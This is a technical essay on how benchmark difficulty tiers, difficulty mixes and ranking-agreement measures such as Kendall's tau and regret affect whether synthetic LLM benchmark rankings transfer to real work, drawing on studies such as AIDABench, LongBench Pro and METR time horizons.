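With GRADS, scores fell with each harder tier for all three models tested and in all three domains. None of the other methods produced a steady fall in any domain. They often added material that wasn't needed to answer the question. For example, TaskCraft's "hard" GitHub questions had chains averaging only 2.55 links, which would make them easy by the GRADS rule.

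Each score rests on 20 questions, so some of the individual drops could be due to chance, and the weakest model fell only from 0.126 to 0.120 on the security questions. The agreement across all nine combinations of model and domain is better evidence than any single drop. Across 335 questions, Opus's score correlated at −0.45 with chain length and at −0.17 with the number of separate branches of evidence. Like the terminal tasks, these questions seem to get harder mainly when one step depends on another. Yang and colleagues warn that any single question's label is only approximate, and that language models, rather than people, judged which links were necessary.

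*PolyReal* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests models on polymer science with 545 questions that experts wrote from their own research and published papers, using material such as laboratory photographs and instrument readings. The experts rated 280 questions as easy, 165 as medium and 100 as hard. All 15 models scored lower at each harder tier. The best model, OpenAI's o3, scored 0.686 on easy questions, 0.561 on medium and 0.430 on hard, using a measure that combines completeness and correctness.

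The tiers overlap with the type of task, so this is weaker support for expert ratings than it looks. The hard tier consists mainly of laboratory safety, reading raw data, and judging a material's uses, while Liu and colleagues give applying basic knowledge as the typical easy task. Across all tiers, o3 scored 0.412 on safety and 0.422 on raw data, but 0.641 on basic knowledge. Much of the fall in scores could therefore come from models being worse at reading photographs and spectra. Scores by tier within a single type of task would show whether the ratings capture any difficulty beyond the type of task.

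### Tiers defined by model failure

Designers can label a query hard when models fail it, which avoids arguments about what makes a query hard. But this penalises the models used to set the labels. Suppose two equally good models each have an independent 50% chance of answering any question correctly. If a designer labels the questions the first model failed as hard, the first model has scored 0% on the hard set, while the second will score about 50%. Rerunning the first model would remove the difference if its failures were only luck, but not if they came from lasting weaknesses.

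This problem predates the current generation of language models. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) studied *adversarial filtering*, which uses a model to remove easy items from a test. They trained many simple classifiers on the model's numerical representations of the items, removed the items that most of the classifiers got right, and repeated the process until few such items were left. They did this with 18 different models as the filter, on four tests of language understanding and common sense.

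Stronger filters produced harder tests. On MNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%, and guessing would score about 33%. But the ranking changed with the choice of filter. When a model served as the filter for its own test, it usually fell several places and never rose. Phang and colleagues trained the ranked models separately from the filters, so luck in a single training run cannot fully explain the drop. Models built on the same pretrained base apparently share some weaknesses.

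Some of the reshuffling was probably noise, because the models all scored within about ten points of each other and small changes in score could reorder them. Filtering also favoured items on which human annotators had disagreed. Some of these may be truly difficult, but others may be ambiguous or labelled with the wrong answer, and counting model failures does not show which are which. Phang and colleagues recommend testing a wide range of models and not using the model that did the filtering to measure how hard the filtered set is.

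A larger panel makes the labels less dependent on any one model. *LongBench Pro*, a test of reading long documents in English and Chinese, uses 15 models to label 1,500 tasks. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *LongBench Pro*, chose five strong, five middling and five weak models, and applied these rules in order:

1. A task is extreme if at most one strong model gets it right.
2. Of the remaining tasks, one is hard if at most one middling model gets it right.
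3. Of those still remaining, one is moderate if at most one weak model gets it right.
4. All other tasks are easy.

The published scores show that the circularity remains. Seven models scored between 44 and 46 overall when allowed to reason before answering. Three of them were among the weak panel models, whose failures define the moderate tier.

| Model | On the panel | Overall | Hard | Moderate | Easy |
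|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | Yes | 44.1 | 36.5 | 31.0 | 67.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | Yes | 44.3 | 37.1 | 30.2 | 67.1 |
| Ministral-3-8B | Yes | 44.5 | 35.0 | 35.3 | 67.1 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | No | 44.7 | 35.9 | 39.3 | 65.1 |
| MiniMax-Text-01 | No | 45.0 | 38.0 | 40.8 | 61.9 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | No | 45.7 | 37.0 | 39.7 | 67.8 |
| Ministral-3-14B | No | 45.8 | 37.5 | 39.4 | 67.6 |

On moderate tasks, the panel members scored between 30 and 35, and the other models scored between 39 and 41. The hard and easy tasks show no comparable difference. On the moderate tier alone, the panel members would therefore look clearly worse, even though the two groups have nearly the same overall scores.

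The tiers are also out of order for some weaker models. Of the 46 models tested, 16 scored lower on moderate tasks than on hard ones, and all 16 had overall scores below 45. This follows from the labeling rules, which require nearly all the weak panel models to fail a moderate task but don't require them to fail a hard one. The two tiers were about equally difficult for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 81.0 on hard tasks and 82.0 on moderate ones.

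The same five strong models also drafted the questions, and Chen and colleagues treated a draft as challenging if at least one of the five got it wrong. People checked the answers, but the five models still influenced both the tasks and their difficulty labels. Designers could reduce this problem by labelling tasks with one group of models and comparing the models in another, or by leaving each model out of the labelling panel when they calculate its own scores by tier.

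### Estimating difficulty and ability together

IRT uses the same record of successes and failures, but it puts models and queries on a common scale. In the simplest version, each model has one number for ability and each query has one number for difficulty:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

If a model's ability equals a query's difficulty, the model has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The chance is 73% if its ability is one unit higher than the difficulty, 88% if it is two units higher, and 27% if it is one unit lower.

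The formula is fitted to a grid with a row for each AI model and a column for each query, where 1 marks a correct answer and 0 a wrong one. A program starts with rough guesses for all the abilities and difficulties, then uses the formula to calculate the expected number of correct answers in each row and column. If a model got more queries right than expected, the program raises its ability. If more models failed a query than expected, the program raises the query's difficulty. It repeats these adjustments until the expected and actual totals match in every row and column, which gives the values that make the observed grid most probable.

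Adding the same amount to every ability and every difficulty would leave the probabilities unchanged, so the program also has to fix a zero point, such as the average difficulty. A query that every model solves or every model fails has no finite difficulty, so the program must drop it or pull its estimate towards the average.

Small panels of models give rough estimates of a query's difficulty. With *n* models, the standard error is at least 2/√*n*, even if the models' abilities are known exactly. This minimum is about 0.37 units for 30 models and about 0.89 for five. An error of 0.89 units is enough to change a model's predicted chance of success from 50% to 71%.

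IRT difficulties still depend on the panel of models. When every model answers every query, the one-parameter version orders the queries exactly by how many models failed them. IRT does add a scale with a definite meaning and a way to compare queries that different groups of models answered, as long as the groups overlap. It also assumes that the same queries are hard for all models. If keyword search does poorly on short queries and dense search does poorly on unusual names, a single difficulty per query can't describe both.

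Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *EIP*, propose an alternative that they previously called RankLLM. Their method repeatedly divides each question's difficulty score among the models that solved it, and each model's ability score among the questions it failed, until the scores stabilize. A model's ability score therefore rises most when it solves hard questions that few others solved, and a question's difficulty score rises most when a strong model with few other failures gets it wrong.

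They applied this to 30 models and 35,550 questions from six existing benchmarks. Removing any one model hardly changed the difficulty ranking of the questions, with a rank correlation of 0.998. The kind of model in the pool mattered more. Difficulties estimated from open-weight models alone correlated at 0.96 with those from the full pool, compared with only 0.78 for proprietary models alone. Each group is part of the full pool, so both figures probably overstate how well the estimates would match those from entirely different models. Pools with a mix of model sizes produced 83% fewer extreme errors than pools of similar-sized models.

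Zhang and colleagues also compared the estimates with the judgments of 20 people. EIP agreed with their consensus 90% of the time, and one-parameter IRT 50% of the time. Agreement with individuals was lower and varied widely, at 37% for one person and 74% for another. Human ratings depend on the rater, much as model-based difficulties depend on the panel of models. A single author's label therefore deserves less trust than a consensus.

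### Comparing tiers across synthetic and real tasks

A team that wants to match a benchmark's difficulty mix to its own work has to label both sets by the same rule, because benchmarks define "easy" differently. An easy task takes one step in Pall's test, up to three linked inferences in GRADS and up to six steps in AIDABench. Real requests also lack the specification that a synthetic query is generated from, so someone has to work out the number of steps or the degree of ambiguity afterwards. Two people doing this independently should mostly agree.

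The label must then predict failure on both sets, for models that weren't used to set it, and within each type of task. If "hard" mostly means "contains a photograph", as it may in PolyReal, the label is a poor guide to how hard a company's text-only requests are.

Each tier must also be equally hard in both sets. Suppose a model gets 60% of the medium synthetic tasks right but only 35% of the medium real ones. By the IRT formula, the medium real tasks would be about one unit harder, even if scores fell from easy to hard in both sets. Two separate IRT fits would not show this difference, because each has its own arbitrary zero. To measure it, the same models have to answer both sets, and the program has to hold their abilities fixed across them.

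But holding abilities fixed assumes that the models' relative abilities are the same on real tasks as on synthetic ones, which is what a study of ranking transfer is meant to test. The designer can avoid this assumption by estimating the shift separately for several models. If the medium real tasks are about one unit harder for all of them, the designer can correct the labels. If the tasks are half a unit harder for one model and two units harder for another, no relabelling will make the tiers equivalent for both, and the order of the models may change as well.

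## How the mix of difficulties changes gaps and order

Even if the difficulty labels are sound and mean the same thing in the benchmark as in real work, the two can contain easy, medium and hard queries in different proportions. This *difficulty mix* affects how far apart the same models score, and sometimes which of them comes first.

### Why gaps are widest in the middle

Take two models with abilities of 0.5 and −0.5 on the IRT scale, and let each answer 100 queries at each of three difficulties. The IRT formula gives these expected scores:

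| Difficulty | Stronger model | Weaker model | Gap in points | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 (easy) | 97% | 92% | 4.7 | 1.5 |
| 0 (medium) | 62% | 38% | 24.5 | 3.6 |
| 3 (hard) | 8% | 3% | 4.7 | 1.5 |

The models are one unit of ability apart in every row, but the gap in points is about five times as wide in the middle as near the ends. Scores can't rise above 100% or fall below 0%, so they bunch together near both limits. *Log-odds*, the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of success to the chance of failure, remove this effect, so the gap is 1 in every row.

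Replacing easy queries with medium ones should therefore widen the gaps, even if the new queries test nothing that the old ones missed. Narrower gaps between agents on realistic coding requests can also be misread, since the agents may just be scoring closer to the lowest possible score.

Still, a wider gap can help show which model is better. The last column of the table divides each gap by its standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance. A gap of 3.6 standard errors is very unlikely to be chance, while one of 1.5 easily could be. It would take about 580 easy queries to separate these two models as clearly as 100 medium ones do. Medium queries are an efficient way to find the better model, provided that the same model is also better on the rest of the work.

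Something similar seems to happen with real requests. The website LMArena ranks models by having people vote between two answers to their own prompts. In November 2025 it launched a separate ranking that uses only the hardest prompts from expert users. LMArena's *Studying the Frontier* compared 139 models and found that the expert ranking separated the best models more clearly than the general one did. Presumably most ordinary prompts are easy for all of these models, so voters see little difference between the answers.

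### Gaps by tier in AIDABench

*AIDABench* reports scores by tier for 11 models, mostly from late 2025. Its 603 data-analysis tasks come from people's daily work, with private details removed. The scores below count the best of three attempts at each task.

| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.34 | 71.31 | 50.54 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.97 | 68.30 | 46.65 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 64.35 | 44.21 | 12.39 |

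Claude's lead over Qwen, a much smaller model, grows from 20.0 points on easy tasks to 27.1 on medium and 38.2 on hard. In log-odds, the lead is 1.09, 1.14 and 1.98, so the growth from easy to medium is nearly all an effect of the percentage scale. From medium to hard, the lead grows in log-odds too. With about 127 hard tasks, that increase is a little over two standard errors, so it is probably not chance. The log-odds are approximate because chart tasks, about a fifth of the total, can earn partial credit.

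The comparison between Claude and Gemini is more awkward for a buyer. Claude trails by 2.6 points on easy tasks, then leads by 3.0 on medium and 3.9 on hard. AIDABench is 29.5% easy, 49.4% medium and 21.1% hard, so Claude's overall lead is

0.295 × (−2.6) + 0.494 × 3.0 + 0.211 × 3.9 ≈ +1.5 points.

If an office's tasks were 80% easy, 15% medium and 5% hard, the same calculation would give about −1.5, and Gemini would come first. If the ratio of medium to hard tasks stays the same as in AIDABench, the two models tie when about 55% of all tasks are easy.

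This reversal is a good illustration but weak evidence about the two models. Gemini's lead on easy tasks is fewer than five tasks out of about 178, and none of the three gaps is much larger than its standard error. Rankings also depend on the number of attempts. Kimi K2 Thinking ranks fourth of the 11 models when each gets one attempt and seventh when the best of three counts, so the scores in the table may be a poor guide for a team whose users will get a single answer.

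The mix of difficulties has little effect on most of the ranking. Applying the office's 80/15/5 mix to all 11 models reverses three of the 55 pairs, which gives a Kendall's tau of 0.89 with the original order. The models in each of those pairs were within 1.6 points of each other on the benchmark. A mix of 5% easy, 15% medium and 80% hard reverses a different set of three pairs, in which the models were at most 2.1 points apart on the benchmark. The mix changes the size of the gaps much more than the order. Claude's overall lead over Qwen is 27.3 points under the benchmark's mix and 22.0 under the office's.

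### When a change of mix can reverse two models

If one model leads in every tier, it leads in any mix of those tiers. The mix can change the order of two models only if their success curves cross, so that one is better on easy tasks and the other on hard ones. Under the one-parameter IRT formula, the curves never cross, because the model with more ability has a higher chance of success at every difficulty.

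In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, estimates how long each task takes a human expert, then fits a separate curve for each agent that predicts success from that time. These curves can cross. An agent's 50% horizon is the task length at which its curve predicts success half the time.

METR estimated a 50% horizon of about 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 (*Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49*) and 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. But at an 80% chance of success, Codex-Max led with 32 minutes to Opus's 27. If success follows a logistic curve in the logarithm of task length, the two curves cross at about 46 minutes. A team with mostly half-hour tasks would then do slightly better with Codex-Max, while a team with mostly three-hour tasks would do better with Opus. The uncertainty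 is large, however, as METR's range for the Codex-Max 50% horizon alone is 75 to 350 minutes, and the five-minute lead at the 80% level could easily be noise.

Two models may also swap places on the problems that people find hardest. *KCSAT-ML* (Park, Kim and Kim, 2026) collects 339 maths problems from Korea's college entrance exam, along with the share of examinees who got each one wrong. Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking scored 61.7% overall and the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking 52.2%. But on the 23 problems that at least 93% of examinees got wrong, the smaller model solved nine and the larger one six. The difference is only three problems, so it may be luck.

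Park and colleagues also found that extra reasoning can help on hard problems and hurt on easier ones, which is a plausible reason for curves to cross. Among 204 problems with human error rates below 60%, they found 11 that the ordinary version of Qwen3-VL-32B usually got right and the reasoning version usually got wrong. On the 23 hardest problems, the reasoning version solved six, while the ordinary version solved none when it had to answer immediately. A buyer comparing a model that reasons at length with one that doesn't should therefore look at each tier separately.

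### How much a mismatch can distort a gap

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, give a general account of this problem. They place each query on a difficulty scale from 0 to 1. For any two models, let Δ(*z*) be the gap between them on queries of difficulty *z*. The gap on a benchmark of *n* queries is then just an average of this curve at the benchmark's difficulties:

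benchmark gap = (Δ(*z*<sub>1</sub>) + Δ(*z*<sub>2</sub>) + … + Δ(*z<sub>n</sub>*)) / *n*

The gap in real use is the same curve averaged over the difficulties of the real tasks. Sun and colleagues measure how much the two mixes differ using the *Wasserstein distance*. This is the least movement needed to turn one mix into the other, counting both the share of queries that moves and how far each one moves along the scale.

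For example, suppose the three AIDABench tiers are placed at 0 (easy), 0.5 (medium) and 1 (hard). Changing the benchmark's mix to the office's then means moving 34.4% of the tasks from medium to easy, a distance of 0.5, and 16.1% from hard to easy, a distance of 1. The total is 0.344 × 0.5 + 0.161 × 1 = 0.333.

Sun and colleagues prove that the benchmark gap and the real gap differ by at most *L* × *W*, where *L* is the steepest rate at which Δ changes along the difficulty scale and *W* is the Wasserstein distance between the two mixes of difficulties. Moving a query along the scale changes the gap on that query by at most *L* times the distance moved. Turning one mix into the other therefore changes the overall gap by at most *L* times the total movement, and *W* is the smallest total movement needed.

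If the real gap is larger than *L* × *W*, the benchmark must put the two models in the right order. A buyer doesn't know the real gap, but the order is also right if the benchmark gap is larger than *L* × *W*, because the error is then too small to reverse it.

| Pair | Lead on AIDABench | Steepest change, *L* | Largest possible distortion | Reversal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude over Gemini | 1.5 | 11.3 | 3.8 | Yes |
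| Claude over Qwen | 27.3 | 22.1 | 7.4 | No |

The gap between Claude and Gemini changes by 5.6 points from easy to medium. That step covers half the difficulty scale, so *L* is about 11.3. The actual distortion was 3.0 points, not far below the limit. For Claude and Qwen, the distortion was 5.4 points, but the lead was far too large for that to change their order.

The theorem assumes that the gap changes gradually with difficulty, and applying it requires estimating *L* for each pair of models from noisy scores. The basic version also doesn't account for chance. A second version does, by adding a margin at 95% confidence of 4.3 points for 500 queries with eight runs each, or 12.1 points with one run each. The usual error is smaller than these worst-case limits, but with one run per query, the guarantee requires a lead of more than 12 points, so it won't help anyone choose between the top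 few models.

The assumption most relevant to synthetic benchmarks is that a model's chance of success depends only on difficulty. If it holds, a generated query and a user's request of the same difficulty must produce the same gap between models. The university and encyclopedia studies showed that this assumption can fail badly when the queries differ in wording.

### Where 25 benchmarks put their weight

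Sun and colleagues applied their measure to 25 well-known benchmarks, mainly in maths, science, coding and agent tasks. On most of these benchmarks, they ran 12 open models of very different sizes and estimated each query's difficulty with one-parameter IRT. For the four agent benchmarks, they used published results from other models.

The researchers had no data on real use, so they compared each benchmark with a uniform mix, which spreads queries evenly from the easiest to the hardest. Ten of the 25 benchmarks were at least 0.10 away from uniform. The distances ranged from 0.036 for CORE-Bench Hard, which asks agents to reproduce published research, to 0.178 for ScienceQA, a set of science questions.

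Sun and colleagues defend the uniform target as the neutral choice for someone who doesn't know at which difficulties the models differ. That seems fair as a default, but few teams' work is spread evenly over a difficulty scale. The distances therefore show that many benchmarks concentrate on a narrow range of difficulties, but not whether that range is wrong for a particular buyer. The scale is also relative to each benchmark, with 0 for its easiest queries and 1 for its hardest, so a difficulty of 0.5 in a school science test isn't comparable to 0.5 in a maths olympiad.

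If one-parameter IRT were exactly right, the models' curves would never cross and changing the mix of difficulties could not reverse the order of two models. Reversals are therefore possible only because real models depart from it. Sun and colleagues found such departures when they counted how often the model with the better overall score did worse on an individual query. This happened in 4% of comparisons on the 2024 AIME, a maths competition, and in 26% on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. An unknown part of this is chance, particularly for MedQA, where each model had only four runs per question. IRT models with two or three kinds of ability could represent crossing curves, but attempts to fit them mostly failed to produce stable estimates.

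### Reweighting to a target mix

A team can correct for the benchmark's difficulty mix by labeling a sample of its own tasks by the benchmark's rule, finding the share in each tier, and weighting the benchmark's tier scores by those shares, as in the office example. A sample of 100 tasks gives the share of easy ones to within about ten points. That is precise enough to choose between Claude and Gemini if the sample is 80% easy, but not if it is 60% easy, because the two models tie at 55%.

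Reweighting also makes scores noisier. With the office's mix, each easy AIDABench task counts 2.7 times as much as it originally did, each medium one 0.30 times and each hard one 0.24 times. If all tasks were equally noisy, the 603 reweighted tasks would give about as precise a score as 270 equally weighted tasks. A benchmark with only 5% easy tasks would be much less useful to this office, because most of the score would depend on those few easy tasks.

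Some scoring rules change the mix of difficulties without reference to any real use. One rule described in *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026) weights each question by the inverse of its average solve rate, so a question that models solve 10% of the time counts nine times as much as one they solve 90% of the time. If every AIDABench task had the average solve rate of its tier, this rule would change the mix from 30% easy, 49% medium and 21% hard to about 21%, 45% and 34%. EIP, the scoring method in *RankLLM* (2026), is also designed to give hard questions more influence. These rules suit someone who wants to know which model can do the hardest tasks, but they move the ranking in the wrong direction for the office with 80% easy tasks.

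A designer can also drop queries from the overcrowded parts of the difficulty scale instead of changing the weights. Sun and colleagues pruned each of eight maths benchmarks towards a uniform mix of difficulties, then compared its ranking of the 12 models with the ranking from the other seven benchmarks combined. The average Kendall's tau rose from 0.802 to 0.848, while random subsets of the same size averaged 0.801.

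That is a small gain, equivalent to putting one or two more of the 66 model pairs in the right order. More than half of it came from Minerva-Math, where tau rose from 0.455 to 0.667, and three of the eight benchmarks didn't improve. The pruning seems to help a benchmark whose ranking initially differs a lot from the others'. But the rankings were compared with those from other maths tests, not with performance on real work, and the difficulty estimates came from the same 12 models being ranked.

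### Difficulties with no queries

Reweighting can't help if the benchmark has no queries at some of the difficulties that matter. If two models differ only at those difficulties, the benchmark will show them as equal however often the team runs it. METR had a version of this problem with Claude Opus 4.5, because its task suite contained too few long tasks to give a confident upper limit for the model's 50% horizon.

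Sun and colleagues measured the widest empty stretch, a range of difficulty with no problems, in each of their 25 benchmarks. In eight of them, it covered at least a tenth of the difficulty scale. The widest was 0.217, on AMC23, a set of 40 problems from another maths competition. Small sets tend to have wide empty stretches, but HumanEval, a coding test with 164 problems, had one of 0.165.

Their remedy, BenchFill, uses a language model to write queries for the empty stretches:

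1. The program picks the widest empty stretch and takes its midpoint as the target difficulty.
2. It finds four existing queries with difficulties close to the target.
3. A language model rewrites each one into four new versions, with nearby queries and their difficulties as a guide.
4. Another model checks the answers, and the program discards any version with a wrong one.
5. The original panel of models attempts the remaining versions, and the program estimates their difficulty while holding the models' abilities fixed.
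6. The new versions join the pool and the search repeats for up to eight rounds, then at least three experts check the version closest to the target.

Adding three queries to each of eight benchmarks reduced the combined width of the three largest empty stretches by 33% on average. Perfect placement would have reduced it by 35%, and rewriting randomly chosen queries with the same budget reduced it by 18%.

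This is a much more reliable way to get a query of a given difficulty than asking a generator for a "hard" one, because models attempt each query before it gets a label. The reported precision, within 0.01 of the target, is probably slightly overstated. The program chose queries because their estimated difficulty was close to the target, and some of those estimates will have been close by luck. New runs would probably put the queries somewhat further from their targets. The experiment also measured only the spacing of the queries, so it is unclear whether filling the gaps makes rankings more accurate.

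### When real tasks differ in kind

A correct difficulty mix fixes only one of the two reasons why a real gap can differ from a benchmark gap. For each tier, let *b* be its share of the benchmark and *r* its share of real work. Let *g* be the gap between two models on the benchmark's queries in that tier, and *h* the gap on real tasks in the same tier. Then, summing over the tiers:

real gap − benchmark gap = Σ (*r* − *b*) × *g* + Σ *r* × (*h* − *g*)

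Reweighting removes the first sum, which comes from the difference in mix. It leaves the second, which comes from differences between benchmark queries and real tasks with the same difficulty label.

The office example shows how much the second sum can matter. After reweighting, Claude trails Gemini by 1.5 points, mostly because it trails by 2.6 on easy tasks. Suppose the office's easy tasks arrive as half-finished notes, and Claude leads by one point on these. With the other two gaps unchanged, Claude's overall lead would be 0.80 × 1.0 + 0.15 × 3.0 + 0.05 × 3.9, or about 1.4 points. Reweighting would then have produced the wrong ranking, even though the original ranking was correct only by accident, since it used the wrong mix of difficulties.

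Reweighting cannot supply a kind of query the benchmark lacks. In the encyclopedia study, fewer of the keyword rewrites directly matched an article's name than real searches, and giving more weight to the easy rewrites would not have made them resemble real searches. Fixing that would require more realistic queries or a sample of real ones.

The mix of task types can matter as much as the mix of difficulties. On *AIDABench*, Claude leads Gemini by 3.1 points on generating files but trails by 0.7 on charts. A team that mostly makes charts would want to weight scores by task type as well as difficulty. But with each extra division, the groups in a benchmark with 603 tasks soon become very small.

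### How few tasks can preserve a ranking

The arithmetic of the two models suggests that running only the tasks of middling difficulty could save money. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) tested this on eight benchmarks where agents do tasks such as fixing software, browsing the web and handling airline customers. These tests are expensive. Running a single agent on the 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified, which tests fixing real software bugs, cost a median of $163.

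Ndzomga's rule keeps the tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents solved. In IRT, a task's information about ability is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance of success. Information is highest when *p* is 50% and falls to half its maximum at about 15% and 85%. To test the rule, Ndzomga selected tasks using one group of agents, then checked whether those tasks ranked other agents in the same order as the full benchmark. In some tests, the other agents used unfamiliar software around the model or arrived later.

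On the seven benchmarks with enough medium tasks, the rule removed 44% to 70% of the tasks. Spearman's rho between the rankings on the remaining tasks and the full rankings averaged 0.94, and the lowest was 0.87. On the same seven benchmarks, rho averaged 0.92 for the easiest tasks and 0.88 for both random subsets and subsets spread evenly over all difficulties. Keeping only the hardest tasks did much worse, with a rho of 0.64 across the study, because a few lucky successes decide the order when nearly every agent fails.

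The advantage of medium tasks over random choice varied a lot between benchmarks. On Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, both methods averaged a rho of 0.98. On Online Mind2Web, a web-browsing test, medium tasks reached 0.92 and random subsets 0.81. The rule failed on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, where only about four of the 65 tasks were in the middle range and rho was 0.74. Easy tasks did well partly because they were often the same as the medium ones, since the easiest half of a benchmark with many hard tasks and few easy ones includes most of the medium tasks.

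The full benchmark contains the selected tasks, so some agreement between the two rankings is expected. If a benchmark were split into two equal halves whose scores had the same variance but were uncorrelated, each half would still have a correlation of about 0.71 with the total. The overlap matters more for medium tasks, which largely determine the full ranking because tasks that every model passes or every model fails don't affect the order. Comparing the selected tasks with the discarded ones would be a harder test.

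Ndzomga gives good evidence that an operator can maintain an existing leaderboard with about half the tasks. Whether the medium tasks also give the right ranking for real work depends on the curves. If two agents' curves cross, a ranking from medium tasks can be wrong for a team whose work is mostly easy or mostly hard. The selection also goes out of date, because tasks that were medium for last year's agents become easy for better ones. Ndzomga recommends running the full benchmark occasionally and selecting new tasks if rho falls below 0.75.

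Despite the poor result for hard tasks, a hard tier can still be useful for ranking models if they don't fail nearly all of its tasks. The hard tier in KCSAT-ML contains the 78 problems that more than three quarters of examinees got wrong, but many current models solve most of them. Park and colleagues split these problems into groups and compared the models' scores on each group with their scores on the whole tier. The average correlation was 0.997 for two groups of 39 and 0.975 for ten groups of seven or eight.

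Here too, each group's problems are also used in the ranking it is compared with. This overlap matters for the groups of 39, which make up half the tier, but much less for the smallest groups, which make up a tenth. The wide range of the models is a more serious limitation, with scores on the full set of 339 problems running from about 4% to 99%. In a group of seven or eight problems, one problem is worth about 13 points, so such a group can tell a weak model from a strong one but can't reliably order two models that are five points apart. The correlations also compare scores rather than ranks, so a few very weak and very strong models can keep them high even if models with similar scores change places.

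## How two rankings are compared

Kendall's tau, Spearman's rho and pairwise accuracy all measure how well two rankings agree. Regret measures how much a buyer loses by choosing the model that the synthetic ranking puts first. Regret can be large even when the correlation between the rankings is high, and it can be zero when the correlation is low.

### Four measures on one example

Suppose five models rank A, B, C, D, E on synthetic queries and B, A, C, E, D on real tasks, with these invented scores:

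| Model | Synthetic rank | Real rank | Real score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 70 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 71 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 64 |
| D | 4 | 5 | 50 |
| E | 5 | 4 | 58 |

Five models make ten pairs. The rankings agree on eight of them and disagree about A and B and about D and E.

- *Pairwise accuracy* is the share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, here 8/10 = 80%.
- *Kendall's tau* subtracts the share in opposite order, which gives (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6.
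- *Spearman's rho* uses the difference *d* between each model's two ranks. With *n* models and no ties, it is 1 − 6Σ*d*²/(*n*(*n*² − 1)). Four models move by one place, so rho is 1 − (6 × 4)/(5 × 24) = 0.8.
- *Regret* is the best real score minus the real score of the chosen model, here 71 − 70 = 1 point.

Without ties, pairwise accuracy equals (1 + tau)/2, so the two contain the same information. *Signal and Noise* (2025) uses pairwise accuracy, under the name decision accuracy, because it is easier to interpret. Rho is usually higher than tau, so a rho of 0.8 in one study is weaker agreement than a tau of 0.8 in another. Rho also changes more when one model moves a long way, because it squares the rank differences. If A fell from first to last and the others kept their order, tau would be 0.2 and rho would be 0.

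### Why weak models raise the correlation

Adding two weak models, F and G, that come sixth and seventh in both rankings raises tau from 0.6 to 0.81 and rho from 0.8 to 0.93, because there are now 21 pairs and the rankings still disagree about only two. The original five are ranked as before, so a buyer who trusts the synthetic ranking still picks A instead of B.

SHELF, the library benchmark, is an example of this. Bommarito compared how 24 models ranked at naming a document's subject and at naming its genre, and found a rho of 0.815. But for the 12 models with the best subject scores, which lie within about five points of each other, the published scores give a rho of 0.44. This lower figure is more relevant to a library that has already ruled out the weak models. An early run with nine small models gave a similar rho of 0.45.

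*The Price of Intelligence* (2026), a study of AI prices, reports an even lower correlation. Among models within a narrow band of ability, raw accuracy on one benchmark had a correlation of 0.21 with the study's estimate of capability. A correlation therefore depends on which models are compared as well as on the two tests, and including a few obsolete models can easily make a benchmark look better than it is.

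### What a buyer loses

Tau gives a swap at the top of a ranking the same weight as one at the bottom. It would be 0.8 whether only A and B changed places or only D and E did. But a buyer who picks the top-ranked model would get one that scores a point lower in the first case and would lose nothing in the second, even though D and E are eight points apart.

*Gold vs. Translation* (2026), which compares native-language benchmarks with translated ones, therefore also counts how many models are in the top three or top five of both rankings. In one Swedish comparison, tau was 0.63, but the strongest models kept their order and most swaps were lower down, so a buyer would have been better off than the correlation suggests. However, counting overlap misses changes of order within the top group. In the five-model example, the top three models are the same on both tests even though the winner changes.

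Even a swap at the top may matter little. Chance reverses the order of close models much more often than that of distant ones, and choosing the second-best of two close models is a small loss. A systematic difference between the tests can cause a larger loss. A buyer who chose o3-mini based on Gill and colleagues' generated negation questions would have had a regret of 9.3 points on the human-written ones, where Llama came first, though that figure is rough because there were few questions. On the quantity questions, o3-mini led both versions, so the regret was zero.

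Measured regret is also biased upwards when the real scores are noisy. Suppose five models are equally good and each real score has a standard error of 3 points. By luck, the highest score will be on average about 3.5 points above that of a model chosen in advance, so the measured regret would be about 3.5 points even though the buyer had lost nothing. Choosing the best model on one half of the real tasks and measuring the difference on the other half avoids this bias.

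The best model may also vary from one request to the next. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (Jin and Syrgkanis, 2026) calculates the regret for each request and then averages it. The paper also explains why records of live use can give a false reference ranking. For example, a user who likes concise prose may pick a model known for it and then rate its answers highly, so the model's average rating partly reflects who chose it. Assigning models to users at random removes this problem, but such experiments disrupt users and tend to be small.

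Jin and Syrgkanis tested how well a small experiment can guide the choice of model, using news summaries from 20 models and simulated usage logs. Choosing models from 20 randomly assigned ratings alone gave an average regret of 0.017 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.013 for the best method that also used 2,000 logged ratings. Using 200 random ratings alone gave a slightly lower regret of 0.012. This is encouraging for a team that can run a small trial, although real logs may be biased in ways the simulation didn't include.

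### Where the uncertainty comes from

The number of shared models is usually the biggest limit on comparing two rankings. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) compared average scores on a set of agent benchmarks with scores on four outside ones. Tau was 0.43 (95% interval −0.28 to 0.84) for an outside benchmark with seven shared models, and 0.57 (0.31 to 0.75) for one with 20. Seven models make only 21 pairs, so reversing one pair changes tau by almost 0.1. *The Price of Intelligence* does not count correlations from fewer than 20 shared models as evidence either way. The only negative correlation it found between two benchmarks came from 11 shared models.

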